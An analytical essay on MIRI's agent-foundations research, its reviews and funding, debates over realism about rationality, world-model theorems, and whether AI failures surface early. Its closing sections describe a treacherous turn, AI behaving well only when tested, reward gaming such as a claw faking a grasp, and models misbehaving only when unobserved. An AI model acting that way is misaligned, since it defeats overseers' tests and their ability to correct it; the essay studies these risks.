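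One adviser would have preferred research like the work on double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way of training a system by reward, tends to overestimate how good the system's situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it also improved the performance of modern systems. The adviser cared more about whether a particular system behaves reasonably than about what it would do with unlimited time. A system that misses some patterns may be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, whereas one that will eventually be right may still be confidently wrong when it has to act.

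Soares thought this was good research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help. In his view, the main disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. A review of five mathematical results could not settle either point.

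### Whether the reviewers could recognise progress

MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, a poor review was weak evidence against the research. Suppose, with made-up figures, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if the progress was real and 90 per cent of the time if it was not. For someone who started at 50 per cent, a poor review would lower the probability that the progress was real only to 47 per cent. A good review would be twice as likely if the progress was real, and would raise the probability to 67 per cent.

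The result depends mostly on the 80 per cent chance that qualified reviewers would miss real progress. If that chance were only 30 per cent, a poor review should lower the estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. The argument that followed the review was largely about how high this chance was.

Soares defended a high figure in an online discussion about MIRI's fundraiser that autumn. He agreed that two of the papers were technically unimpressive. Garrabrant and his co-authors had finished the proof in the online-learning paper in less than a week. But Soares thought the difficult step had come earlier, when Garrabrant noticed that simple ways of keeping mathematical beliefs consistent and simple ways of learning from patterns did not work together. Separating the two problems had helped produce logical induction. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the theorems were to prove once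 somebody had the idea.

The way the papers were chosen partly supports this defence. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might contribute and to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped write. The outside reviewers could not see logical induction, MIRI's best result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

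Open Philanthropy also left out MIRI's paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns players who learn about one another and must start by giving some probability to each other's real strategies. Soares had given that paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review, far higher than he gave any of the four papers the outsiders read. MIRI had submitted it, but it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria. In hindsight, Soares would have replaced the two unimpressive papers with this one and another on cooperation between programs. There were few papers to choose from, because MIRI had published only ten directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

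One critic was unconvinced by MIRI's explanation, which the critic thought made it look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, and the critic could hardly imagine a fairer hearing. The critic thought it more likely that the research was weak than that all these people had failed to understand it. Soares admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the review, and that the size of their disagreement had surprised him. He said he had learned that even excellent researchers in the field did not find his reasons obvious.

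Another participant in the wider debate thought the advisers might share a blind spot, because all four had a machine learning background or favoured methods based on it. Someone replied that Christiano knew MIRI's work better than almost anyone outside the institute and had started out following its approach. This reply addresses doubts about Christiano's knowledge well, but changing his mind did not make him neutral.

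Dewey returned to this question in 2017. He thought the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims and conclusions accurately, and had praised the work that impressed them. If poor communication explained their opinions, he would have expected more misunderstandings and outright dismissal. He also noticed that AI researchers had taken an interest in other problems from MIRI's agenda, such as corrigibility, so they were not rejecting everything associated with the institute.

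Dewey gave one contrary example, MIRI's decision theory. He was fairly sure it was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because the few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought so. Yet it had few supporters in the profession, which he attributed to social dynamics and communication problems. He could have explained the lack of support among AI researchers the same way, but he knew of no comparable group who had studied the rest of the work closely and been impressed.

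### What Dewey's probabilities mean

Dewey's doubts concerned highly reliable agent design, the part of the agenda that seeks a complete and principled account of reasoning. He put rough numbers on four different propositions:

| Estimate | Proposition |
|---|---|
| 25% | The theory would apply to advanced AI systems |
| 20% | If the theory reached a high level of maturity and people did little other safety research, it would significantly help them build safe AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible |
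| 75% | Other research, especially on learning from people, is more promising |
| 10% | A mature theory would significantly help even if people also did a reasonable amount of other safety research |

He put question marks after the 25 and the 75. The 25 per cent reflects his doubt that early advanced systems would fit the theory's concepts. He reached 20 per cent after also considering how few AI researchers supported the work.

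The fall from 20 to 10 per cent implies that in half of the cases where the theory would otherwise help, other research would achieve the same result without it. The 75 per cent does not enter this calculation directly because it compares how promising two lines of research are, and the less promising one could still make a difference.

None of these figures is the chance that MIRI would succeed. The 10 per cent assumes that researchers have already developed the theory to maturity, so it leaves out the risk that they never do so or do so too late. If the chance of reaching maturity were 50 per cent, the overall chance of significant help would be about 5 per cent.

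Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the work. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so a donation could pay for research that would not otherwise happen. MIRI could also grow with more money, whereas arranging new work elsewhere usually took a lot of staff time. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and experienced. He thought it would be wrong to give their views only a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

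However, he thought most of the value of funding AI safety at the time came from bringing capable people into the field, and this theory attracted few of them. He concluded that there should be enough of this research to keep gathering evidence about its usefulness and to give other researchers a chance to become interested. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

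One commenter drew a much stronger conclusion from the same number, and thought everyone available should work on a line of research if it has a 10 per cent chance of being instrumental to human survival. That would follow if those people had nothing better to do and if adding them made success much more likely, but Dewey's 75 per cent was a reason to think that many of them had better things to do.

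### Larger grants and fewer publications

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

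MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) accurately presented this as a more favourable view of its technical output. But Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research because of the balance of the advisers' opinions. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Carl Shulman, a researcher, had bet the critic $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be more favourable. He won and gave the money to MIRI.

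Open Philanthropy's later grants are weaker evidence of its view of the research. In 2019 it gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, although its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A grant of $7,703,750 in 2020, set the same way, was the largest MIRI had ever received. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for two years.

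Over those two years, the new grant was worth nearly eight times as much per year as the 2016 grant. The increase is weak evidence of technical progress, because the only new technical judgement Open Philanthropy described was one person's opinion of one result. Funding also kept rising after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless its staff decided to release them. By then MIRI's researchers were also writing software to look for new ways to build AI that would be easier to understand than systems trained by today's machine learning methods. They wanted what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. They did not expect the software to compete with existing systems.

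Soares gave several reasons for the secrecy. Explaining unfinished ideas took time away from research, and he thought the ideas were not yet much use to anyone else. He also worried that a better understanding of safe AI might help people build more powerful AI, and he used two examples from mathematics to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. The method guards against rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing MIRI's results would be safe if they were like interval arithmetic, but they might be like probability theory.

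MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. Soares expected the policy to speed up their work, but he acknowledged that it would make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors whether the work deserved support.

That last drawback was especially serious for this programme because Soares had hoped that MIRI's record would help outsiders judge its choice of problems, and the new policy hid much of that record. In the same update, for example, he wrote that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI can trust its successors. He said that a paper would appear "soon. Or, at least, eventually", so until then readers could not check the claim.

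### The institute's own verdict

In 2015, before MIRI adopted this policy, Soares gave outsiders a clear goal to check, a fully naturalized version of AIXI by 2020, which he called a very ambitious benchmark. This would have been a theory of ideal reasoning for an agent that is part of its own world. He thought logical induction was a promising step towards it. MIRI's staff also forecast their progress in each research area every year, a job that Garrabrant took over from Soares, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

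In 2018 Soares listed what he considered the institute's successes, including early statements of problems such as corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle, several decision theories, and logical induction. He did not claim that AI developers were using any of them, and said they were not supposed to. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. Later that year MIRI described some of its recent public results in agent foundations as "relatively small" compared with papers it had not yet released.

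MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research the institute began in 2017. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. In 2018 he had written that none of the researchers involved expected the work to end soon.

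This verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study. MIRI highlighted two new frameworks from that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. Both are relevant to the benchmark Soares had set for 2020, but MIRI did not claim to have met it.

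An important reason MIRI abandoned the project was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard it would be to make it safe. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the research. MIRI's research leaders were no more hopeful about most safety proposals from other groups, so they did not adopt one instead. This episode is the clearest evidence from inside the institute about whether its researchers could finish in time, though outsiders could not examine the project's details.

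In January 2024 MIRI extended this pessimism to the whole field, which it thought was very unlikely to make AI safe quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Public interest since the release of ChatGPT had given it some hope of government action, so it prioritised policy and communication over research, though it continued to fund some technical work. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood the subject far better.

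Many readers welcomed the change. One objected that MIRI would probably have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. This could help fulfil MIRI's prediction that the research could not be finished in the time available. But if MIRI was right, gaining more time was the most useful thing anyone could do for the research.

According to a footnote to the announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares personally believed that humanity should not attempt to solve the technical problem at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human minds first, for example by copying them into computers, and leave the problem to the more intelligent people who resulted. Several readers replied that copying a mind was probably decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so the plan would depend on a very long pause. One also worried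 that a person with superhuman abilities might accidentally destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares put their view of the danger in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their pessimism supports the critics who doubted that the institute could complete its theory in time, but not those who thought the theory unnecessary, because Yudkowsky and Soares still expect disaster if people build such a machine without understanding it.

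When MIRI (2025) asked for donations, a reader wanted to know why a rational funder should choose it over other organisations. One employee, giving a personal view, replied that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because the team did a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. That is a success by Yudkowsky's 2016 standard of conceptual clarity, but it is still far from a theory that designers could use to determine whether a machine is safe to switch on.

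## Would the theory apply to the machines that get built?

A finished theory could still fail the third test, because it might describe machines that nobody builds. Dewey estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that highly reliable agent design would apply to advanced AI. Much of that chance came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. This now seems less likely, since the most capable systems are still large trained neural networks. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a general theory of reasoning can help with these systems.

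### Dewey's reasons for doubt

Dewey understood the research as a search for complete axiomatic descriptions. Each would be a set of axioms that fully describes some part of reasoning, and researchers would choose the axioms because they, or their consequences, seem desirable in themselves. He had four reasons to doubt that such descriptions would apply:

- He had found no case in which anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoids a problem.
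- Researchers found it extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems to such descriptions, and their attempts had generally taught them less than other theory and experiments had.
- A practical machine can only approximate the ideal, and the approximation may lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.
- The concepts in the theory may be very different from the ones that best explain how early advanced systems work.

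His test case was AIXI, the ideal agent that treats every computer program as a possible environment. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which it is based, were very close to what the institute wanted, but neither seemed to have been useful for real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but the institute hoped for much more.

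An approximation of AIXI has to leave out programs that are too long or too slow to run. If the program that describes its surroundings is one of those, the approximation's predictions may never become accurate.

The mismatch of concepts could be a problem even if the theory is correct. If a neural network predicts its next input, someone might be able to describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or might fail.

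He acknowledged that there might be no successful examples because too few people had tried. He thought new attempts would be very informative and were the most likely thing to make him more confident in the theory. In the discussion of his essay, he suggested AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a case to try. The rules of Go determine which moves win, but nobody can do the full calculation, so AlphaGo has to estimate the result. This is a form of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and the institute's theory might help explain how such a program could fail.

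Another participant suggested that the theory might cover only part of a machine. When several processes in a program share data, they may change it at the same time or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to specify that any process that needs a resource will eventually get it. This specification doesn't cover the program's appearance or memory use, but it makes the part it does cover much easier to get right. A theory of decision-making could help in the same way if an AI had a separate part that made decisions. It is harder to see how designers would use the theory on a neural network, where they may not know which part makes the decisions.

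### Soares's replies

Soares agreed that AIXI's influence had been limited. He thought this was partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as favouring simple explanations and searching a tree of possible moves, so people who knew the parts gained little from the combination. He preferred to compare the institute's research with the work of Thomas Bayes on probability, Alan Turing on computation, Claude Shannon on information and Judea Pearl on cause and effect. Theories like these help engineers choose the right formal tools and judge whether they are making progress.

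Bayes's rule shows how a theory can apply to a system that nobody understands. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease. A test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 9 per cent of those who don't. By Bayes's rule, a patient who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. If a neural network outputs 90 per cent, a doctor can tell that this is far too high without knowing how the network reached it.

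So Soares was right that an ideal theory can be useful without describing how a machine works. But Bayes's rule only helps the doctor find a particular kind of mistake. It does not show that the network is safe to use, which is what the institute wanted designers to know in advance. Soares's examples are also theories that succeeded, so they can't show how often attempts to find such a theory fail.

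He had also argued that a rule of thumb will probably fail if it approximates an ideal method that would fail. This is a good reason to study ideal methods, even if no machine will ever match them. But the argument applies to a neural network only if the network approximates the ideal method in question, and Dewey said researchers had found this very hard to establish.

Soares's other reply was that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first, so the theory might not have to fit neural networks. According to one participant, he gave Pearl's causal models as an example of an insight that makes AI better. If a design that people understood also worked better, developers would adopt it for their own reasons. The participant had seen no good argument for expecting such a design, and the institute's search for one had largely failed by 2020.

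### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether a precise theory of intelligence exists. In September 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named the belief that it does "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute. In Ngo's comparison, a realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment.

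Ngo thought this belief made many other ideas seem natural, including that there is an ideal decision theory, that AGI will very likely be an agent, and that coherent extrapolated volition roughly makes sense. He was sceptical because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is messy. He did not consider AIXI a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

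He recognised that people can do many things evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest that their messy intelligence has a simple core. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that does not make fitness easy to formalise.

One critic objected that biologists can define fitness quite precisely in terms of an organism's descendants. Ngo replied that people can also define intelligence as average performance on a wide range of tasks. That definition provides a way to measure intelligence, but he was asking for a model of how it works. He accepted that computational learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data, was some evidence for realism, but thought it was still unclear whether the theory would help people build more intelligent systems.

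Another participant compared what people had made with each type of concept. Satellite navigation depends on the theory of relativity, but the participant struggled to name anything in everyday life that depends on a mathematical understanding of fitness. They thought the theory of natural selection had probably been very influential in medicine once biologists combined it with knowledge of genes. If intelligence is like fitness, a loose theory of agents might similarly become useful once researchers know much more about what happens inside neural networks.

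Not all of the institute's researchers were realists in Ngo's sense. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he did not believe in a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency, and thought AI safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about it.

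By 2020 Ngo preferred to reframe the disagreement as a question of how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the AIs people are worried about. This question is easier to investigate, because researchers can prove something about an ideal agent and then check whether it holds for a real one. Ngo has since come to hold a view very close to the realism he had criticised.

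### Which arguments need a precise theory

People who agreed that the research was worthwhile could still expect different things from it. Rice and Manheim reviewed the published and informal debate, consulted people on both sides, and separated four arguments for the work:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Does it need a precise theory? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with safety, such as a better understanding of how flawed decision procedures fail | No | The work might do harm by speeding up the development of more capable AI |
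| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which people cannot make advanced AI safe | No | Other research also clarifies concepts, and loose concepts may be too far removed from real machines |
| Precise specification | A way to build at least one advanced AI that people understand and can trust | Yes | The theory may not exist, may be too costly to use, or may come too late |
| Prediction | A way to work out roughly what any given AI will do | Yes, and it must cover machines built by any method | The theory may not exist, or may not be enough to make AI safe |

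The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, but it does not show that anyone should prefer this research to other safety work. According to the other three arguments, this research is the most important kind of safety work, and nobody can make advanced AI safe without it.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can still use it two or more levels away from what it directly describes. Economists, for example, have tried to explain markets in terms of individual preferences, and inflation and recessions in terms of markets. In AI, the theory describes ideal agents, developers would apply it to machine learning methods, and those methods would produce the advanced system. A theory that loses 1 per cent of its accuracy at each level keeps about 98 per cent after two levels, while one that loses 30 per cent at each level keeps only 49 per cent.

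One critic of this definition thought it more important to know how much accuracy a theory loses at each level. Economists often do better with a simple model of rational people, which they know is wrong, than with a more realistic psychology. They can partly estimate the errors in the simple model, but do not know how the errors in the psychology add up.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the institute's theories would always be too imprecise to use at two or more levels. He made an exception for clearer thinking about AI itself, such as understanding why people might not be able to simply unplug a dangerous machine. He was more worried about work on reasoning in general, which can affect the final system only through machine learning.

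Rice and Manheim found that Dewey could have been answering either of the two arguments that need a precise theory, and how serious his doubts are depends on which one he meant. If the aim is to predict what any AI will do, the theory has to work for neural networks, and the difficulty of relating it to them is a very serious problem. If the aim is to specify one safe AI, the theory doesn't have to explain neural networks, because designers can build something else. The objection then becomes that other people may build something more dangerous first.

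The researcher John Wentworth argued that a theory of agents might help people predict what a neural network will do without following every calculation, though nobody at the institute seemed to have made this argument. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate a gas's behaviour from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they can predict very little of interest without statistical mechanics. Because of Rice's theorem, a theory of agents could not predict the behaviour of every possible program.

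Another participant in the debate proposed a compromise between a full proof and a rule of thumb. Researchers would prove that an impractical algorithm is safe, then design a practical one that resembles it. Q-learning, an example of the impractical kind, keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Under suitable conditions, these estimates provably converge on the right values. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and can handle far harder tasks, but the participant knew of no such proof for it. This shows that a theory with guarantees can lead to a useful method for neural networks, but it also supports Dewey's worry about approximations, because the guarantee did not carry over.

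### Reasoning that nobody designed

Jessica Taylor explained why the institute worried about machines that lack such guarantees. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which emerges from the top level and which they do not understand by default. AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched possible moves and trained by playing against itself, but not the calculations its neural network had learned to perform when judging a move.

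Taylor set out the institute's main concern as follows:

1. The first AIs powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at planning, which includes predicting the results of their actions and working towards distant goals.
2. Current methods will not produce good planning at the top level.
3. So the planning will take place in subsystems that the designers do not understand.
4. It will probably come with a more or less random goal, one that does not match what people want.
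5. If AI development continues on its present course, it will therefore produce powerful AIs with the wrong goals, and cause a catastrophe.

The institute hoped to find a simple core of good planning and persuade people to build AI around it, so that the planning would be at the top level. Soares said he would have been less worried if designers needed this core to build a highly capable AI. He expected people who understood good planning could put it in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

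One reader doubted that the first very powerful AIs would be good general planners. They might plan well only within a limited subject, as AlphaGo does within Go. That possibility is less reassuring now that a single language model can work on a very wide range of tasks. The reader also wondered whether training would limit the goals a subsystem could have. Someone replied that it would not limit them much, because systems with very different final goals may behave similarly while pursuing them.

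Taylor's distinction matters for today's machines because developers of language models understand the training method much better than the reasoning it produces. A theory of how to program good reasoning by hand does not apply to that reasoning. The developers would need a theory that holds for any sufficiently capable agent, whatever method produced it. Taylor also thought nobody had clearly shown that topics such as decision theory were the right way to study good planning.

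### A theorem about any capable agent

In 2025 people were still arguing about whether agent foundations was relevant to real systems. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant. One critic replied that experiments are needed to test whether the mathematics matches anything real. Another thought the persistent lack of any connection between ideal agents and real systems was a reason to doubt that the ideal agents were relevant. A defender said the aim was a theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

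*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the best recent example of a theory that holds regardless of how an agent was made. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment. Some researchers had hoped that a very general agent could work without such a model and only react to what it observes.

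The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1, an agent that could at best succeed 80 per cent of the time must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem does not require the agent to have consistent preferences or any particular internal design.

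The proof is a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 30 per cent of the time. An examiner asks the agent to pull it 20 times. With its first action, the agent must choose either "at most *k*" or "more than *k*", and it succeeds if the number of times the lever works fits its choice. A perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" whenever *k* is 5 or less and "at most *k*" whenever it is 6 or more. By finding where the choice changes, the examiner learns that the lever works roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the time, without seeing it pulled. The examiner can do this for every action and every possible result.

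If the true probability of a result is *P*, the error in the examiner's estimate is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. This maximum shrinks towards zero as the agent handles longer goals, even if it often fails. But for an outcome that happens once in a thousand times, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the outcome's probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still model rare events very poorly, and these may be the most important events for safety.

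The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a partial model from such an agent's choices, because those choices can be perfect without depending on the exact probabilities.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, because real agents also fail at some things. But this environment has only 2,000 probabilities to estimate. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts could have about 10<sup>30</sup> states, far too many to examine one at a time.

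This result supports the idea that researchers can prove precise things about capable agents in general. It is also relevant to proof-based safety, which needs an accurate model of the world. Richens and colleagues suggest that people who cannot model some part of the world themselves could extract a model from an agent that operates there and use it to check the agent's plans. They leave scalable methods to future research.

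However, the method requires the examiner to set the agent's goal, and so to know it already. It recovers what the agent has learned about its environment, while the institute mainly worried that an AI's goals would be wrong. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent's choices may contain a world model that the agent doesn't use to plan.

People often take the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, who cite it as a warning, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, the controller always acts the same way in the same state. A controller that took the same action in every state would meet that condition, even though it had learned nothing about the system.

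### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see all of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, which studies AI agents through basic mathematics (*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*). The British agency ARIA funded the research.

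For agents that act at random, *δ* must be below one half. An agent allowed to do half as well as possible could toss a coin between the examiner's two options, and the examiner would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit the method still works, though less accurately than for agents that do not act at random.

For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes also found a way to use much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences of steps. The error then shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n* instead of 1/√*n*. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01. An agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer goals before its choices reveal an accurate model.

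Surprisingly, the result for agents that cannot see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. For the goals used in the proof, the agent can do as well as possible by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random until the right things happen. It has to know the probabilities to make that first choice well.

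Whether the theorem applies depends on how it defines success. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that saw nothing useful could perform perfectly without knowing how the world works. If the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, moving at random might no longer be good enough, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false. People usually care how long a machine takes, so this is an important gap between the theorem and the agents that companies build.

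Neither result is an example of what Dewey asked for. The proofs use standard ideas from reinforcement learning and temporal logic, not logical induction or the institute's decision theories, and neither paper uses the theory to fix a fault in a commercial system. Richens's experiment did show that a general theorem about agents can guide a test of a trained agent, and that the test can work even when the agent does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Researchers would come much closer to meeting Dewey's challenge if they extracted a model from a widely used AI agent and found a dangerous mistake in that model before the agent acted.

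## Do failures show themselves in time to be corrected?

As long as no theory fits neural networks, developers have to find a network's faults by watching what it does. If serious faults appear early and people can fix them, safety may not depend on the institute's theory, and the theory would then fail the fourth test. Supporters of the theory think the worst faults may stay hidden until people can no longer correct them.

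### Early warnings and the treacherous turn

In 2017, Dewey argued that even if the institute was right and developers without its theory would face many important problems that nobody had thought of, some of those problems would probably cause failures in weaker systems first. Researchers who cared about advanced AI would then notice the failures and could work out what they didn't understand. He thought this more likely than no such failure appearing until AI was powerful enough to have an extremely large impact.

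He cautioned that the early failures might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection to the missing theory. He was also fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not appear in earlier systems at all.

He was thinking of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a much more general AI in an isolated environment and finds that its behaviour also improves with its intelligence. They release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom's explanation is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

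The AI in this story may have behaved well in order to gain strength, but a treacherous turn does not require a long deception. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom also considers an AI that malfunctions in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure put too much trust in their next design.

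*Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, attributes the change to an AI's growing power. An AI that cannot take what it wants by force does better by cooperating and trading, and one that cannot resist being shut down has a reason to seem friendly. Both reasons disappear once the AI is powerful enough, even if its goals have not changed.

Safety tests cannot distinguish a safe AI from an unsafe one that behaves well whenever anyone tests it. This weakens one objection to Bostrom, which is that every test provides new evidence, so enough good results should settle whether an AI is safe. Suppose people initially give an AI a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of having an ordinary fault that each test has a one-in-ten chance of catching, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe but behaving well whenever it is tested. A hundred good results practically rule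 out the ordinary fault. The chance that the AI is safe rises to 50/60, or about 83 per cent, and more tests of the same kind cannot raise it above that.

Both sides can therefore expect some failures early and others late. They disagree about whether people who study and fix the early failures will learn enough to prevent the late ones.

### What each view predicts about today's systems

Bostrom's AI plans far ahead. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explained how ordinary training could produce hidden misbehaviour in a system with much more modest abilities:

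1. Developers train a model on human feedback, which rewards it for *appearing* harmless as well as for getting useful results.
2. The people giving the feedback make mistakes. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, and got rewarded because it looked as if it was holding the ball.
3. The model learns about itself and its training, which Ngo and his co-authors call situational awareness. An early version of GPT-4 got 85 per cent of the answers right on a set of questions about this.
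4. The model can then misbehave only when it predicts that nobody will notice.
5. Developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch. The model may learn to behave properly or to misbehave more subtly, and it is hard to tell which.

Neither Dewey nor Bostrom was writing about language models, but their arguments suggest different expectations for them:

| Question | If early warnings are enough | If the worst failures stay hidden |
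|---|---|---|
| What do tests find as models improve? | Failures that resemble the ones in real use | Fewer and fewer of the failures that matter |
| What happens after developers train a failure away? | It stays away in new situations | It returns where the tests do not reach |
| Who finds the failures? | Mostly the developers, before serious harm | Increasingly outsiders, or nobody |
| What do people learn from one failure? | Enough to prevent related ones in stronger models | How to fix that failure only |

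Both views allow for clumsy deception in today's models, because unless the ability to deceive people arrives all at once, there should be a period in which models try and get caught. A supporter of the early programme will see such cases as the first signs of what Bostrom described, and a critic will see them as proof that the signs are visible. Finding deception therefore does little to settle the disagreement, and it matters more whether people are getting better or worse at finding it.

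### Good behaviour in ordinary use

Chat assistants trained on human feedback are useful to many people and mostly do what their users ask. In 2025 Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's and found none that was "egregiously misaligned", although all showed some concerning behaviour in simulated environments. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading the models' private reasoning.

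A critic of the early programme would say that training has put these models in Christiano's crater of good-enough behaviour. A supporter would say that Bostrom's story begins with a long period of helpful AI, and that in Yudkowsky's example the AI trained on smiles also starts by telling jokes and doing favours. Both views predict useful assistants at this stage, so the models' usefulness is little evidence for one over the other.

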